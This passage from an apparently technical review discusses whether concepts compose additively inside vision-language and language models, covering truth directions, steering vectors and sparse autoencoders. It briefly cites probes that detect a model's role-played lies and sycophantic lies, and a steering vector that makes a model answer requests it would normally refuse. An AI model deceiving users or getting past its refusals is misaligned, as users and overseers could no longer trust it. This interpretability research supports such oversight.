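Models also do worse as captions get longer. Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models*, tested whether binding failures explain this too, using captions built from labeled photographs. For a caption about a dark brown sofa in a living room, they made wrong versions by replacing one element at a time, such as "sofa" with "chair". They then split the caption into short statements, one for each element, and tested each statement against the same replacement.

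Most of the decline in accuracy with caption length had causes other than combining the elements. If combining them were the whole problem, models would do much better on the short statements. For captions with objects and attributes, the advantage on short statements was 2.4 percentage points for OpenCLIP, 12.7 for SigLIP 2 and 11.9 for Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, a recent and much larger model. NegCLIP and CE-CLIP did worse on the short statements. Each additional attribute in a caption lowered accuracy at spotting a wrong attribute by 2.4 to 4.1 points.

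Gandhi and colleagues call the attribute task attribute binding, but a model that represents an image as a bag of concepts could pass it. They chose replacements that don't appear anywhere in the image's labels, so a model can reject "white sofa" because nothing in the image is white. Their results show that CLIP-type models have trouble representing many concepts at once, which is a separate weakness from assigning attributes to the wrong objects.

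### Hot dogs, small elephants and fake guns

Adding concepts sometimes fails even for a single object, because some phrases don't mean "a thing to which both labels apply". The exact cause depends on the phrase.

"Hot dog" is a fixed phrase, so a dataset that gets its labels by splitting captions into words will wrongly label a photo of a sausage in a bun as containing a dog. If the labels are correct, a model should fail the test, because a model that placed "hot dog" at the sum of hot and dog would confuse the food with an overheated animal. The sensible fix is to treat the phrase as one concept. "Green house" is harder because it can mean a house painted green or, if the writer misspelled "greenhouse", a building for plants. If the caption doesn't make clear which is meant, the label is ambiguous, and an embedding somewhere between the two meanings shouldn't count as a model error.

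A small elephant is small only compared with other elephants. Suppose a model represents height on a logarithmic scale, and "small" means 30 percent shorter than usual. A typical elephant is about 3 meters tall and a mouse about 3 centimeters, but "small" lowers both by the same amount, 0.36 in natural logarithms, so the additive rule is exact. A classifier with a single threshold for "small" still fails, because the small elephant is far bigger than any mouse. This failure comes from the label, which doesn't state the comparison. The model would be wrong if it represented the usual size of elephants correctly but still shifted it by the wrong amount.

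A fake gun isn't a gun, so an annotator who follows the dictionary will never mark anything as both "fake" and "gun", which leaves that cell of the grid empty. An annotator who goes by appearance will mark both, and adding the two concepts may then work well for images. A fixed vector for "fake" is unlikely to capture the meaning, though, because the word changes different properties each time. A fake gun can't fire, whereas a fake diamond is made of the wrong material. This problem lies in the additive rule and remains even with good labels. An image model that can't tell a convincing replica from a real gun hasn't failed at composition, because the difference isn't visible.

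In Stein and colleagues' nested example, a "(small blue) car" is small and blue, while a "small (blue car)" is small by the standards of blue cars. "Old car factory" is a clearer case, since either the cars or the factory may be old. The sum old + car + factory is the same for both readings, so neither the additive rule nor a flat list of labels can represent the difference. A model that used context to give the two readings different embeddings would do worse on a test of additivity because it correctly distinguished them. Role matrices could help here too, with one for the thing described and another for its description.

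### What the restriction to one object costs

Supporters of additive structure define it for independent attributes of one object, such as color and shape, so a failure on two-object scenes or on "hot dog" doesn't contradict their definitions. But this narrow scope limits what anyone can do with the resulting vectors, because ordinary photographs usually show several objects.

A detector for red spheres can add an image's score for red to its score for sphere, as in Stein and colleagues' test. Among scenes with two objects that differ in both color and shape, drawn from n colors and m shapes, (n − 1)(m − 1) contain a red sphere. Another (n − 1)(m − 1) contain a sphere of another color and a red object of another shape. If all scenes are equally common, an additive detector that perfectly recognizes red and sphere will be wrong half the time it reports a red sphere.

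Cutting the image into objects first would restore the single-object case, but the program that does the cutting has to solve the binding problem. Editing whole objects is another option. Uselis and colleagues subtracted one object's vector from CLIP's embedding of a CLEVR scene and added the vector for the same object with one property changed. Probes read the edited scene correctly 98 percent of the time. But this method needs a vector for every kind of object, which for CLEVR means 96 vectors, compared with 15 for the separate shapes, sizes, materials and colors.

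## Do labeled concepts compose inside language models?

Text has no renderer settings from which to read concept labels, and a word can appear in a sentence without the concept applying to anything. "The ball is red" states that the ball is red, "the ball is the color of a ripe tomato" implies it, and "the ball is not red" denies it. A researcher who labels these sentences by searching for the word "red" will miss the second and mislabel the third.

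The researcher also has to decide where in the model to look. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector for each token at each layer. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so a ten-token sentence yields 320 vectors. In models of this type, a token's vectors depend only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's vectors can reflect the whole sentence.

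Truth is the most thoroughly studied case. Inserting "not" into a statement reverses its label, so researchers can check whether a truth vector also works for negated statements.

### Finding where a model represents truth

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, chose the location by experiment. They gave Llama 2 13B some labeled examples, followed by the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada", which the model had to label TRUE or FALSE. They then ran the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true, and copied vectors from this run into the first, one at a time. The copied vectors that affected the answer were at the city's name, at the end of the statement, and near the position where the model gives its answer.

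Marks and Tegmark studied the vector for the full stop at the end of each statement. When they used the vector for the last word instead, the largest differences between statements sometimes came from the word itself, so statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false.

In the 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2, the representations of true and false statements on a single topic formed visibly separate groups. Probes also transferred between topics. Those trained on number comparisons, some with "larger" and some with "smaller", were over 95 percent accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words.

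But the direction from false to true sometimes differed between kinds of statements. The directions for "larger" and "smaller" statements were roughly opposite in the 13B model but aligned in the 70B model. Within the 13B model, the directions for statements about cities and for their negations were opposite in early layers, at right angles somewhat later, and aligned in later layers.

### How "not" splits the truth signal

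Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain this with two directions. They approximate a statement's vector as

a ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

where τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector μ is the average for statements with the same topic and polarity (affirmative or negated). The general truth direction, t_G, always points from false to true. The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

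For example, let t_G be (1, 0) and t_P be (0, 2), and set the averages μ to zero:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | "Paris is in France": (1, 2) | "Paris is in Japan": (−1, −2) |
| Negated | "Paris is not in Japan": (1, −2) | "Paris is not in France": (−1, 2) |

The two true statements average to (1, 0) and the two false ones to (−1, 0), so the usual ground-truth vector for "true" is (1, 0). But the step from false to true is (2, 4) for affirmative statements and (2, −4) for negated ones. These steps differ by (0, 8) because truth and polarity interact, and the interaction accounts for 80 percent of the squared length of each statement's vector.

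Averaging over affirmative and negated statements gives a good truth detector, because the part that reverses under negation cancels out. But the average is misleading about composition because it hides this interaction between truth and polarity, which prevents any sum of a "true" vector and a "negated" vector from reproducing the four combinations of true or false with affirmative or negated. Stein and colleagues' true/false test, where the ground-truth vectors scored 0.625, crossed truth with topic rather than polarity, so it couldn't have detected the interaction.

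A researcher with only affirmative statements would get the direction (1, 2), which combines t_G and t_P. Its dot product is −3 with the true negated statement and +3 with the false one, so a probe using this direction gets both wrong. If t_P were (0, 1), both dot products would be zero and the probe would be guessing. If t_P were shorter still, the probe would be right. In general, when t_G and t_P are perpendicular, the cosine between the affirmative and negated truth directions is

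(‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²) / (‖t_G‖² + ‖t_P‖²).

As t_P shrinks relative to t_G, the two directions go from opposite to perpendicular to aligned, which is the sequence Marks and Tegmark saw across layers.

Whether t_P counts as an interaction depends on which attributes the researcher chose. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" both pair a city with its own country, and both have a positive second coordinate. So t_P is also an ordinary concept vector for "this city and this country belong together". If the researcher instead chooses this pairing and polarity as the attributes, t_G becomes the interaction. A model that only added a vector for the pairing to a vector for "not" would have no truth direction, because "not" has to reverse how the pairing affects truth.

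### What Bürger and colleagues found

Bürger and colleagues estimated the two directions from six topics, including cities, chemical symbols and inventors, in layer 12 of Llama 3 8B. On topics left out of the fitting, t_G separated true from false with an AUC close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements. The AUC for t_P was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones, as the formula predicts.

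They also averaged the true statements and the false statements within each dataset, to remove variation unrelated to truth. Two principal components, closely aligned with t_G and t_P, then explained more than 60 percent of the remaining variance, compared with about 10 percent in the raw vectors. The pattern also appeared in Gemma, Mistral and Llama 2 models. But with both directions removed, a probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, so some of the signal is specific to a topic.

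A detector that uses t_G and adjusts for polarity was 94 percent accurate on new topics, about the same as logistic regression. On replies that Llama wrote while playing a role, such as an estate agent who wants to hide a termite problem, the detector distinguished clear lies from clear truths 94 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for logistic regression.

### Newer models and harder statements

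Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained truth probes on affirmative statements and tested them on the negated versions. The probes beat chance on none of six topics in Llama 2 7B, four in Llama 3.1 8B, and all six in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. This is a low bar, since any AUC above 0.5 counted as success. The truth signal seems to come from training, because probes on a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with random weights had AUCs of 0.50 to 0.58 for affirmative statements about animals, compared with 1.0 for the trained model.

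The share of truth-related variance that each direction explains changes a great deal between layers. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) measured these shares in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. At layer 7, t_P explains about 38 percent and t_G about 10 percent. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues used, each explains about 33 percent. In the middle layers, t_G explains more than t_P.

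If the directions are perpendicular, these shares imply an angle of about 126° between the affirmative and negated truth directions at layer 7, and 90° at layer 12. This fits the results for probes trained on affirmative city statements, which ranked negated ones almost exactly backwards in layers 4 to 10 but worked well on them in the middle layers. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the model's processing, not a universal property of truth directions.

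Two studies of Qwen models also found a general truth direction. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) applied the same two-by-two design to Qwen2.5-1.5B. In a separate test on pairs of statements, a single truth direction had an AUC of 0.938, compared with an average of 0.588 for shuffled labels. A full linear probe reached 0.989, so one direction leaves out some of the available information. *Social Priors* (2026) refitted Bürger and colleagues' method on Qwen3-32B, and t_G separated true from false perfectly within each polarity. On 200 other statements, its AUC was still 0.94 to 1.00 in 15 fine-tuned versions of the model.

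These successes involve simple facts. Poulis and colleagues also used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUC of only 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact also made the probe's weight vector nearly perpendicular to the one from the bare statement.

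That angle is weaker evidence than it seems, because the data hardly vary along many directions in these spaces, and those directions can't affect a classification. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) compared probes for different kinds of truth in Llama 3.3 70B. A cosine that gives more weight to directions in which the test data vary predicted how well a probe would transfer with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine.

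Ying and colleagues found that probes transferred well between facts, definitions, logic, fiction and ethics. The probes nearly failed on sycophantic lies, in which a model abandons its own answer to agree with the user, but a probe trained on all these kinds of statement together did well on each. Probes can therefore fail to transfer because their training data contained too few kinds of statement, as with probes trained only on affirmative statements.

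Attributes other than polarity can cause this problem. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studies a game in which a model's role determines whether it should answer truthfully or deceive. In honest roles, the true answer and the prescribed answer always match, so a probe trained only on those roles can't distinguish the two answers.

### Truth, plausibility or wording?

True sentences are usually more probable than false ones, so a truth direction might represent only how probable the text is. Marks and Tegmark found that the correlation between a statement's truth and the probability Llama 2 70B assigns to it was 0.85 for statements about cities and 0.95 for translations of Spanish words, but −0.63 and −0.89 for their negations. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country, even though "France" makes the statement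 false.

Probability therefore behaves like t_P, so a truth vector from affirmative statements alone is open to this objection. The objection is weaker for t_G, which works for both affirmative and negated statements. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to tell likely from unlikely endings of text that makes no factual claim. These probes did well on the Spanish translations but worse than chance on some datasets where true statements are less probable.

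*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checked for cues in the wording by training classifiers on the text alone and comparing them with Marks and Tegmark's probes. After training on number comparisons, the text classifier was 49 percent accurate on Spanish translations, while the probes were 97 percent accurate in both the 13B and 70B models, so wording can't explain the probes' transfer. But after training only on "larger" statements, the text classifier got every "smaller" statement wrong, and the probes were only 7 percent accurate in the 13B model and 55 percent accurate in the 70B model. The 13B probe might have learned little more than which numbers go in which position.

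Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, reworded statements without changing the facts in them. They added typos, rearranged sentences to sound like Yoda, and translated them into French and Spanish, then trained new probes on the altered statements. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probes' AUCs began at 0.96 or higher and fell as the text became less probable. Haller and colleagues conclude that the truth representations depend on superficial resemblance to the training data. But the model's own true-or-false answers deteriorated faster than the probes. A truth probe should do worse if the model can no longer match a statement to the fact, and this may explain some of the decline.

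A model might represent more than the probability of one sentence because whether a statement is true can help predict the text that follows. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer model on artificial text in which true statements tend to occur with other true statements. The model first memorized the facts, then developed a direction separating true from false, which improved its predictions of later text. However, a direction learned this way might represent "text from a reliable source" rather than truth.

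Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that even t_G could represent what people commonly believe, because their simple statements are both true and widely accepted. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) also acknowledges that its truth probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. In its favor, the study found that a probe for what people believed in a past era was nearly perpendicular to its truth probe, although two unrelated directions would probably be nearly perpendicular too.

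The labels for negated statements have another weakness, because a model may not process "not" correctly. In *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026), Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 2 preferred the right completion for only 50 to 56 percent of negated prompts, where guessing would give 50. Negation did shift their probabilities consistently, so the models detected it but didn't use it reliably. A truth vector could therefore score low because of this failure rather than because its direction was estimated badly.

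### Concepts as pairs of words

Park, Choe and Veitch define concepts using the words a model can produce rather than labeled sentences. A language model represents the context as a vector λ and each token in its vocabulary as a vector γ. The probability that a token comes next is proportional to exp(λ·γ), the same form CLIP uses to match an image with a caption.

In this account, the concept male–female is the change from "king" to "queen", and also from "roi" to "reine" in French. These are counterfactual pairs, whose words differ only in the concept. The concept has a linear representation if the differences γ(queen) − γ(king) and γ(reine) − γ(roi) point in the same direction. The differences can have different lengths, so this condition is weaker than additive structure, which requires the four vectors to form a parallelogram.

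Gender and language are "causally separable" because they can vary freely, and the four royal words cover every combination of the two. English-to-French and English-to-German are not separable, because no word can result from both changes.

Ordinary angles between token vectors are partly arbitrary. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that multiplying every token vector by an invertible matrix A, and every context vector by the inverse transpose of A, doesn't change any prediction. Suppose the vectors for two concepts are (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45° apart. If A turns (x, y) into (x − y, y), they become (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are perpendicular.

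Park and colleagues resolve this by choosing an inner product, a rule for measuring lengths and angles, that makes separable concepts perpendicular. They call it the causal inner product. Their concrete choice is

⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀ Σ⁻¹ y

where Σ is the covariance matrix of all the token vectors in the vocabulary. This amounts to whitening the token vectors before measuring angles.

The choice also relates the angle between two concepts to how an intervention on one affects the other. Let x be the token direction for gender and y the one for language. Adding Σ⁻¹x to the context vector changes the log odds between "king" and "roi" in proportion to xᵀΣ⁻¹y. If gender and language are perpendicular under the causal inner product, that change is zero, so the model becomes more likely to output "queen" rather than "king" but no more likely to output French rather than English. According to *A Survey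 on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Park and colleagues showed in this way that several meanings of "linear" can agree, including directions shared by word pairs and concepts that a linear probe can measure.

Much of this is assumed. The researcher decides which words differ in only one concept and which concepts are separable, and a causal inner product is defined as one that makes separable concepts perpendicular. One can measure whether the differences between paired words point in similar directions, and whether the inner product based on Σ makes the chosen concepts perpendicular. The first measurement is more informative, because unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular anyway. The argument about side effects applies only to the final context vector, since the rest of the network processes any change made in an earlier layer before it reaches the output.

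*Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that one word pair can represent several concepts, as "king" and "queen" do in chess, and that some concepts have no word pair. Truthfulness has none, so the method can't produce t_G.

### From pairs to hierarchies

Park and colleagues later extended the account to categories. Their ground truth was WordNet, a database in which people recorded, for example, that a dog is a mammal and a mammal is an animal. The extended account predicts that the step from the vector for "animal" to the vector for "dog" is perpendicular to the vector for "animal". The reasoning is that changing a context from dogs to cats should affect which animal comes next but not whether the next word is an animal.

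Averaging alone would produce this pattern, without any hierarchy. Suppose n random vectors of length L are nearly perpendicular to each other, and call their average the category vector. Its dot product with each of the n vectors is about L²/n, and so is its dot product with itself. Subtracting the category vector from any of the n vectors therefore leaves a vector whose dot product with the category vector is about zero. This would explain why Golechha and colleagues found similar results with random data.

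There is better evidence that models group concepts as WordNet does. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) studied symmetric parts of the WordNet tree and found that the directions of greatest variation separate broad categories, while those with less variation separate finer ones. The pattern appears in large language models and in word2vec, a much simpler method that learns word vectors from which words occur near each other. The paper concludes that the hierarchical geometry is real but need not come from exactly perpendicular concept directions. The statistics of text seem enough to explain this match between the models and WordNet's labels.

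### Does the model use the direction?

A probe can find a direction that has no effect on the model's output. Researchers can test for an effect by changing the activations along that direction and checking whether the model's answers change.

Marks and Tegmark asked Llama 2 to label statements about Spanish words as TRUE or FALSE and added a truth vector, estimated from other data, at the end of each false statement. On their scale, 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does genuinely true ones. These are the results for the 13B model:

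| Data used to estimate the vector | Difference of means | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| "Larger" statements | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| "Larger" and "smaller" statements | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.05 |

The difference of means did much better, but it also had the advantage of a longer vector. Marks and Tegmark set each vector's length so that, according to its own probe, adding it would turn the average false statement into the average true one. For the difference of means, that length is the full distance between the two averages. For logistic regression, it is only the part of that distance along the probe's weights, which is shorter whenever the two directions differ.

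The most surprising result is in the last row, where a vector that represents likely text, from data with no true or false statements, worked nearly as well as one from data about cities. Marks and Tegmark suggest this is because truth and probability are closely correlated for the Spanish words. The experiment therefore shows that the vector affects the model's answers about truth, but not that it represents truth.

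Negated statements would better distinguish the two possibilities. If later layers use t_G to determine whether a statement is true, adding t_G should push the model toward TRUE on every statement. If they use t_P as information about whether two things belong together, adding t_P should push the model toward TRUE on affirmative statements and FALSE on negated ones. Bürger and colleagues left interventions on the two directions to future work.

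Ying and colleagues tested whether a general truth direction affects answers. They steered Llama 8B while it compared right and wrong answers to 1,024 factual questions. Steering along directions specific to one kind of truth raised the log odds of the right answer by 0.05 on average, while steering along the general direction lowered them by 0.07. Both effects are small, changing the odds by about 5 and 7 percent. One explanation they offer is that a general direction is a mixture of specific ones, and that a probe can read this mixture even though the model doesn't use it as a unit.

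### Adding several vectors at once

If concepts compose, steering a model by adding two concept vectors to its activations should produce both effects and no others. If the vectors have length 1 and a cosine of c, adding both moves the activations by 1 + c along the first vector. A cosine of 0.5 therefore makes this movement 50 percent too large, and a cosine of −0.5 halves it. Perpendicular vectors don't change the movement along each other, but the length of their sum still grows, to 1.41 for two vectors and 1.73 for three. Adding a long vector can move the activations outside their normal range.

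*Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) combined vectors for the language of a reply, for conciseness, and for jailbreaking (getting a model to answer requests it would normally refuse). It reports that adding the vectors works reliably if the analyst picks a suitable layer and strength for each one. The language and jailbreaking vectors, which are nearly perpendicular, combined well. Combining language and conciseness became less reliable in later layers, where the cosine between their vectors is higher. These results fit the arithmetic, but three attributes give only three kinds of pair, so other differences between the pairs could explain the results.

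*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) reports less favorable results from several ways of applying two vectors at once. Every method reduced trait expression by at least 15 percent. Many replies were partly incoherent, and often one trait dominated the other. The best compromise was to give both vectors the same length and add them at layer 20. This kept replies coherent in both models tested and weakened the traits only moderately, but the two traits were still unevenly expressed. The tests used the same setting and automatic judge as the extraction of the vectors, so the losses did not come from moving to a new task.

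Some combinations shouldn't be additive. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026) studies how a model decides whether one sentence makes another true, false or unknown. If the sentences describe the same event, the answer depends on their polarity, meaning whether one negates the other. If they describe different events, the answer is "unknown" regardless of polarity. The part of the representation for whether the events match therefore controls whether the part for polarity affects the answer. Changing both parts together produced the intended answer more reliably than changing either alone. But the polarity part didn't work reliably when moved between sentence pairs about the same event and pairs about different events, so it isn't a fully reusable component.

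### Changing a city's country

*RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark by Huang and colleagues, tests whether methods for locating an attribute inside a language model can be used to change that attribute without side effects on others. For example, a method might identify the part of the activations that represents a city's country. The tester runs the model on a prompt about Paris, but replaces that part of the activations with the same part from a prompt about Tokyo. If the method is right, the model should now complete "Paris is in the country of" with "Japan", but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". A method has to pass both tests because replacing the whole representation of Paris with that of Tokyo would pass the first.

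Huang and colleagues compared five families of methods on Llama 2 7B. The best was a version of distributed alignment search, which uses an optimizer to find directions that can be swapped between prompts to change an answer. Their version also trains the directions to leave other attributes unchanged. Some attributes were harder to separate than others, and the separation emerged across the model's layers.

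Requiring no side effects is debatable when facts depend on each other. If Paris were in Japan, it would also be in Asia, and most people there would probably speak Japanese. A model that also changes the continent and language after the swap would seem to have entangled attributes, even if it stores the country separately and only infers the rest. Color and shape don't have this problem, because being red doesn't imply being a sphere.

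### Can an intervention succeed for the wrong reason?

Intervening on a direction can show that it affects the output, which measuring angles and sums can't. But a direction can affect the output even if the model doesn't normally use it, a problem Makelov, Lange and Nanda described in 2023.

Suppose a model has three coordinates. The first is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, but later layers ignore it. The second is 0 for every normal input, although later layers would respond to it if it changed. The third is also +1 or −1 for true and false, and the model uses it to answer. The answer is TRUE if

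2 × (second coordinate) + (third coordinate)

is positive. A false statement is at (−1, 0, −1), which gives −1, and a true one is at (1, 0, 1), which gives +1.

Swapping only the part of the activations along the direction (1, 1, 0), from the true statement to the false one, adds (1, 1, 0) to the false statement and moves it to (0, 1, −1). The result is 2 − 1 = +1, so the answer changes from FALSE to TRUE. The swap succeeds completely even though it leaves the third coordinate, the only one the model normally uses, unchanged. The swap uses the information about truth in the first coordinate to change the second, which changes the answer.

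Swapping the coordinates separately exposes the problem, because neither swap has any effect. Later layers ignore the first coordinate, and the second is 0 in both statements. A test for side effects wouldn't help if the second coordinate affects only answers about truth.

Methods that search for directions by their effect, such as distributed alignment search, are especially prone to this error because they accept any direction that produces the desired effect. The difference of means, here (2, 0, 2), is safer in that it leaves out the unused second coordinate, whose average is the same for true and false statements. But it still includes the first coordinate, which the model ignores, and adding the difference vector at several times its natural length can push the activations into a range that normal text never produces.

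## Can anyone establish which concepts a foundation model has learned?

Even perfect labels can't establish that red is one of the components of a model's embeddings, because the model may have learned different concepts from the ones people labeled.

Suppose researchers train a network on transcripts of Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs. The color of every disc after every move can be worked out from the transcript. But the network might represent each disc as belonging either to the player about to move or to the opponent, which is more useful for predicting the next move. A black disc is then "mine" on about half of the moves and "theirs" on the rest, so the average embeddings for black and white on a given square are nearly the same. A researcher could conclude that the network doesn't represent the discs, although it represents all of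 them. To correct the mistake, someone would have to think of relabeling the discs as "mine" and "theirs".

### Four explanations for one failure

A test of composition can fail because the labels are wrong, because the concept vectors are poorly estimated, because the model combines concepts by a different rule, or because it has no such structure. A single result can fit all four explanations. Suppose the average embeddings are (1, 1) for red cubes, (1, −1) for red spheres, (−1, 1) for blue cubes and (0, −1) for blue spheres. Exact addition would put the blue spheres at (−1, −1), so the test fails. Any of these could be the reason:

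- Half of the images labeled "blue sphere" really show red spheres, which moves the average from −1 to 0.
- The dataset has only four images of blue spheres. If their first coordinate has a standard deviation of 2, an error of 1 in the average is unremarkable.
- The model moves spheres half as far as cubes when the color changes.
- The model has a separate vector for every combination, and the one for blue spheres has nothing to do with the other three.

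Looking at the images again shows whether their labels are correct. Collecting 400 images instead of four reduces the typical sampling error from 1 to 0.1. If most photographs of blue spheres were taken in warm light, more of the same data won't separate the effects of color and lighting, but a renderer can vary the two independently.

The other two explanations are harder to separate. The rule that spheres move half as far fits these four averages exactly, so they can't test it. Adding more colors would test it, because under the rule every change of color should be half as large for spheres, while separate vectors give no reason to expect this. But if the rule fails, someone can always propose a more flexible one that fits the data. Researchers can therefore rule out particular kinds of structure in a model but can't show that it has none.

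### The same data from different concepts

A successful test is also ambiguous because different sets of concepts can explain the same data equally well, which is called the identifiability problem. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that unlabeled data can't reveal the independent factors behind a dataset without further assumptions.

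The argument is simplest for two factors with normal distributions. Let c be an object's color on a scale from blue to red, and s its size on a scale from small to large. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, and they are independent. Now define two other factors:

u = (c + s)/√2 and v = (c − s)/√2

A high u means large and red, and a high v means small and red. The probability density of c and s depends only on c² + s², which equals u² + v². So u and v are also independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. A program could draw u and v at random, convert them back to color and size, and render the same images with the same frequencies. No number of unlabeled images could show whether the original program used color and size or u and v.

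Uniform factors are easier to identify than Gaussian ones. If color and size are uniformly distributed, the data fill a square, and rotating it by 45° produces a diamond, in which the new factors aren't independent. When factors combine linearly, this is enough to find the original axes, as long as the factors are independent and not Gaussian. But if the program can transform the factors in any way, the original factors again can't be identified. Transforming each uniform factor into a Gaussian one, rotating the pair, and transforming both back gives two independent uniform factors that each mix color and size.

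The problem also applies to a model's own concepts. Suppose a model builds its embeddings by adding multiples of one vector for u and one for v. Each embedding is then also a sum of a color vector and a size vector. A researcher with labels for color and size would find that those vectors add perfectly, and nothing in the sums would reveal u and v. Additive structure therefore shows that the labeled concepts fit the embeddings, but not that they are the model's own units. (The difference only matters if a later part of the model treats u differently from c, for example by applying a threshold to it.)

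Interventions can remove some of this ambiguity. If two images differ only in size, the difference between their embeddings gives a direction for size. But whoever made the images chose to change size. To find u this way, a researcher would have to change u alone, and so would already need to know what u was.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image datasets with known factors. Random seeds and settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to identify good models without labels. The proof covers arbitrary data, though. As they explain in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), real data has structure that the proof doesn't account for, and this structure may lead some methods to the true factors in practice.

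### What sparsity can settle

Most recent work relies on sparsity, the assumption that only a few concepts apply to any one input. In the example above, suppose color and size are usually zero and never both nonzero. The data form a cross instead of a round cloud, and the arms of the cross lie along the axes. With rotated axes, each point on an arm would have two nonzero coordinates instead of one.

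Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove a more general result. They assume that a language model's embedding of a text x has the form

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

where each a is the vector for one concept and each z is that concept's strength in x. At most K of the strengths are above zero for any text, and small sets of the vectors are not close to redundant. They also assume that every set of K concepts occurs together somewhere, with strengths that vary freely.

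Under these assumptions, no other dictionary of M vectors can reproduce the embeddings exactly with K vectors per text. No dictionary of any size can reproduce them with fewer than K per text. A dictionary with fewer than M vectors needs at least 2K vectors for some texts. Peng and colleagues call the concepts in the unique dictionary atomic features. They point out that the theorem doesn't prove that any real model has these features.

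They give the example of a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort until the person has to describe a tree on its own, which requires both "sidewalktree" and another new word, "nosidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" can be described at least as briefly and are much more useful.

This argument works less well for color and shape. Trees occur without sidewalks, but no object has a color without a shape, and in the grids used to test composition no object is both red and blue. Suppose a model represents each object by adding one of three color vectors to one of three shape vectors, always at the same strength. A dictionary of those six vectors needs two to represent each object, while a dictionary of the nine combinations needs only one. A method that favors sparsity could therefore return "red cube" as a single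 concept even if the model uses "red" and "cube". Separate concepts have an advantage when the dictionary is too small to hold every combination. With 100 colors and 100 shapes, separate concepts take 200 vectors and combinations take 10,000.

### Do sparse autoencoders find the same features twice?

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns, without labels, to approximate each of a model's embeddings as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Its encoder calculates a strength for each dictionary vector and sets most strengths to zero. Its decoder multiplies the vectors by their strengths and adds them up. Training brings this sum as close as possible to the original embedding. Researchers call each vector, together with its strengths, a feature.

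If these features were the model's basic units, two autoencoders trained on the same model should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its counterpart in the other autoencoder. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and looked for each feature in the other 95, comparing only the decoder vectors.

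| Study | Model | Dictionary size | Features that reappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 33,000 | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,000 | about 75% on average |

The looser criterion may explain part of the higher figure for GPT-2. Even matched features are only approximately the same, since vectors with a cosine of 0.7 are about 45° apart. In Pythia 160M, Paulo and Belrose found less overlap when dictionaries were larger and when more features were active at once. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64 percent of features were stable across seeds with 64 active at once, 56 percent with 128, and almost none with 256.

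Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are "a pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" and not a complete list of what the model uses. However, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features mattered less than the stable ones. The unstable features were active less often, and their descriptions more often mentioned fragments of words. Removing them affected GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable features, even when the team removed four times as many unstable ones.

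Individual unstable features rarely reappeared across seeds, but together they spanned a similar subspace each time. This resembles the problem with u and v, where two runs can produce the same plane with different axes. In a synthetic model with known features, Gerasimov and colleagues also recovered some groups of features only as subspaces.

### Features that split or absorb others

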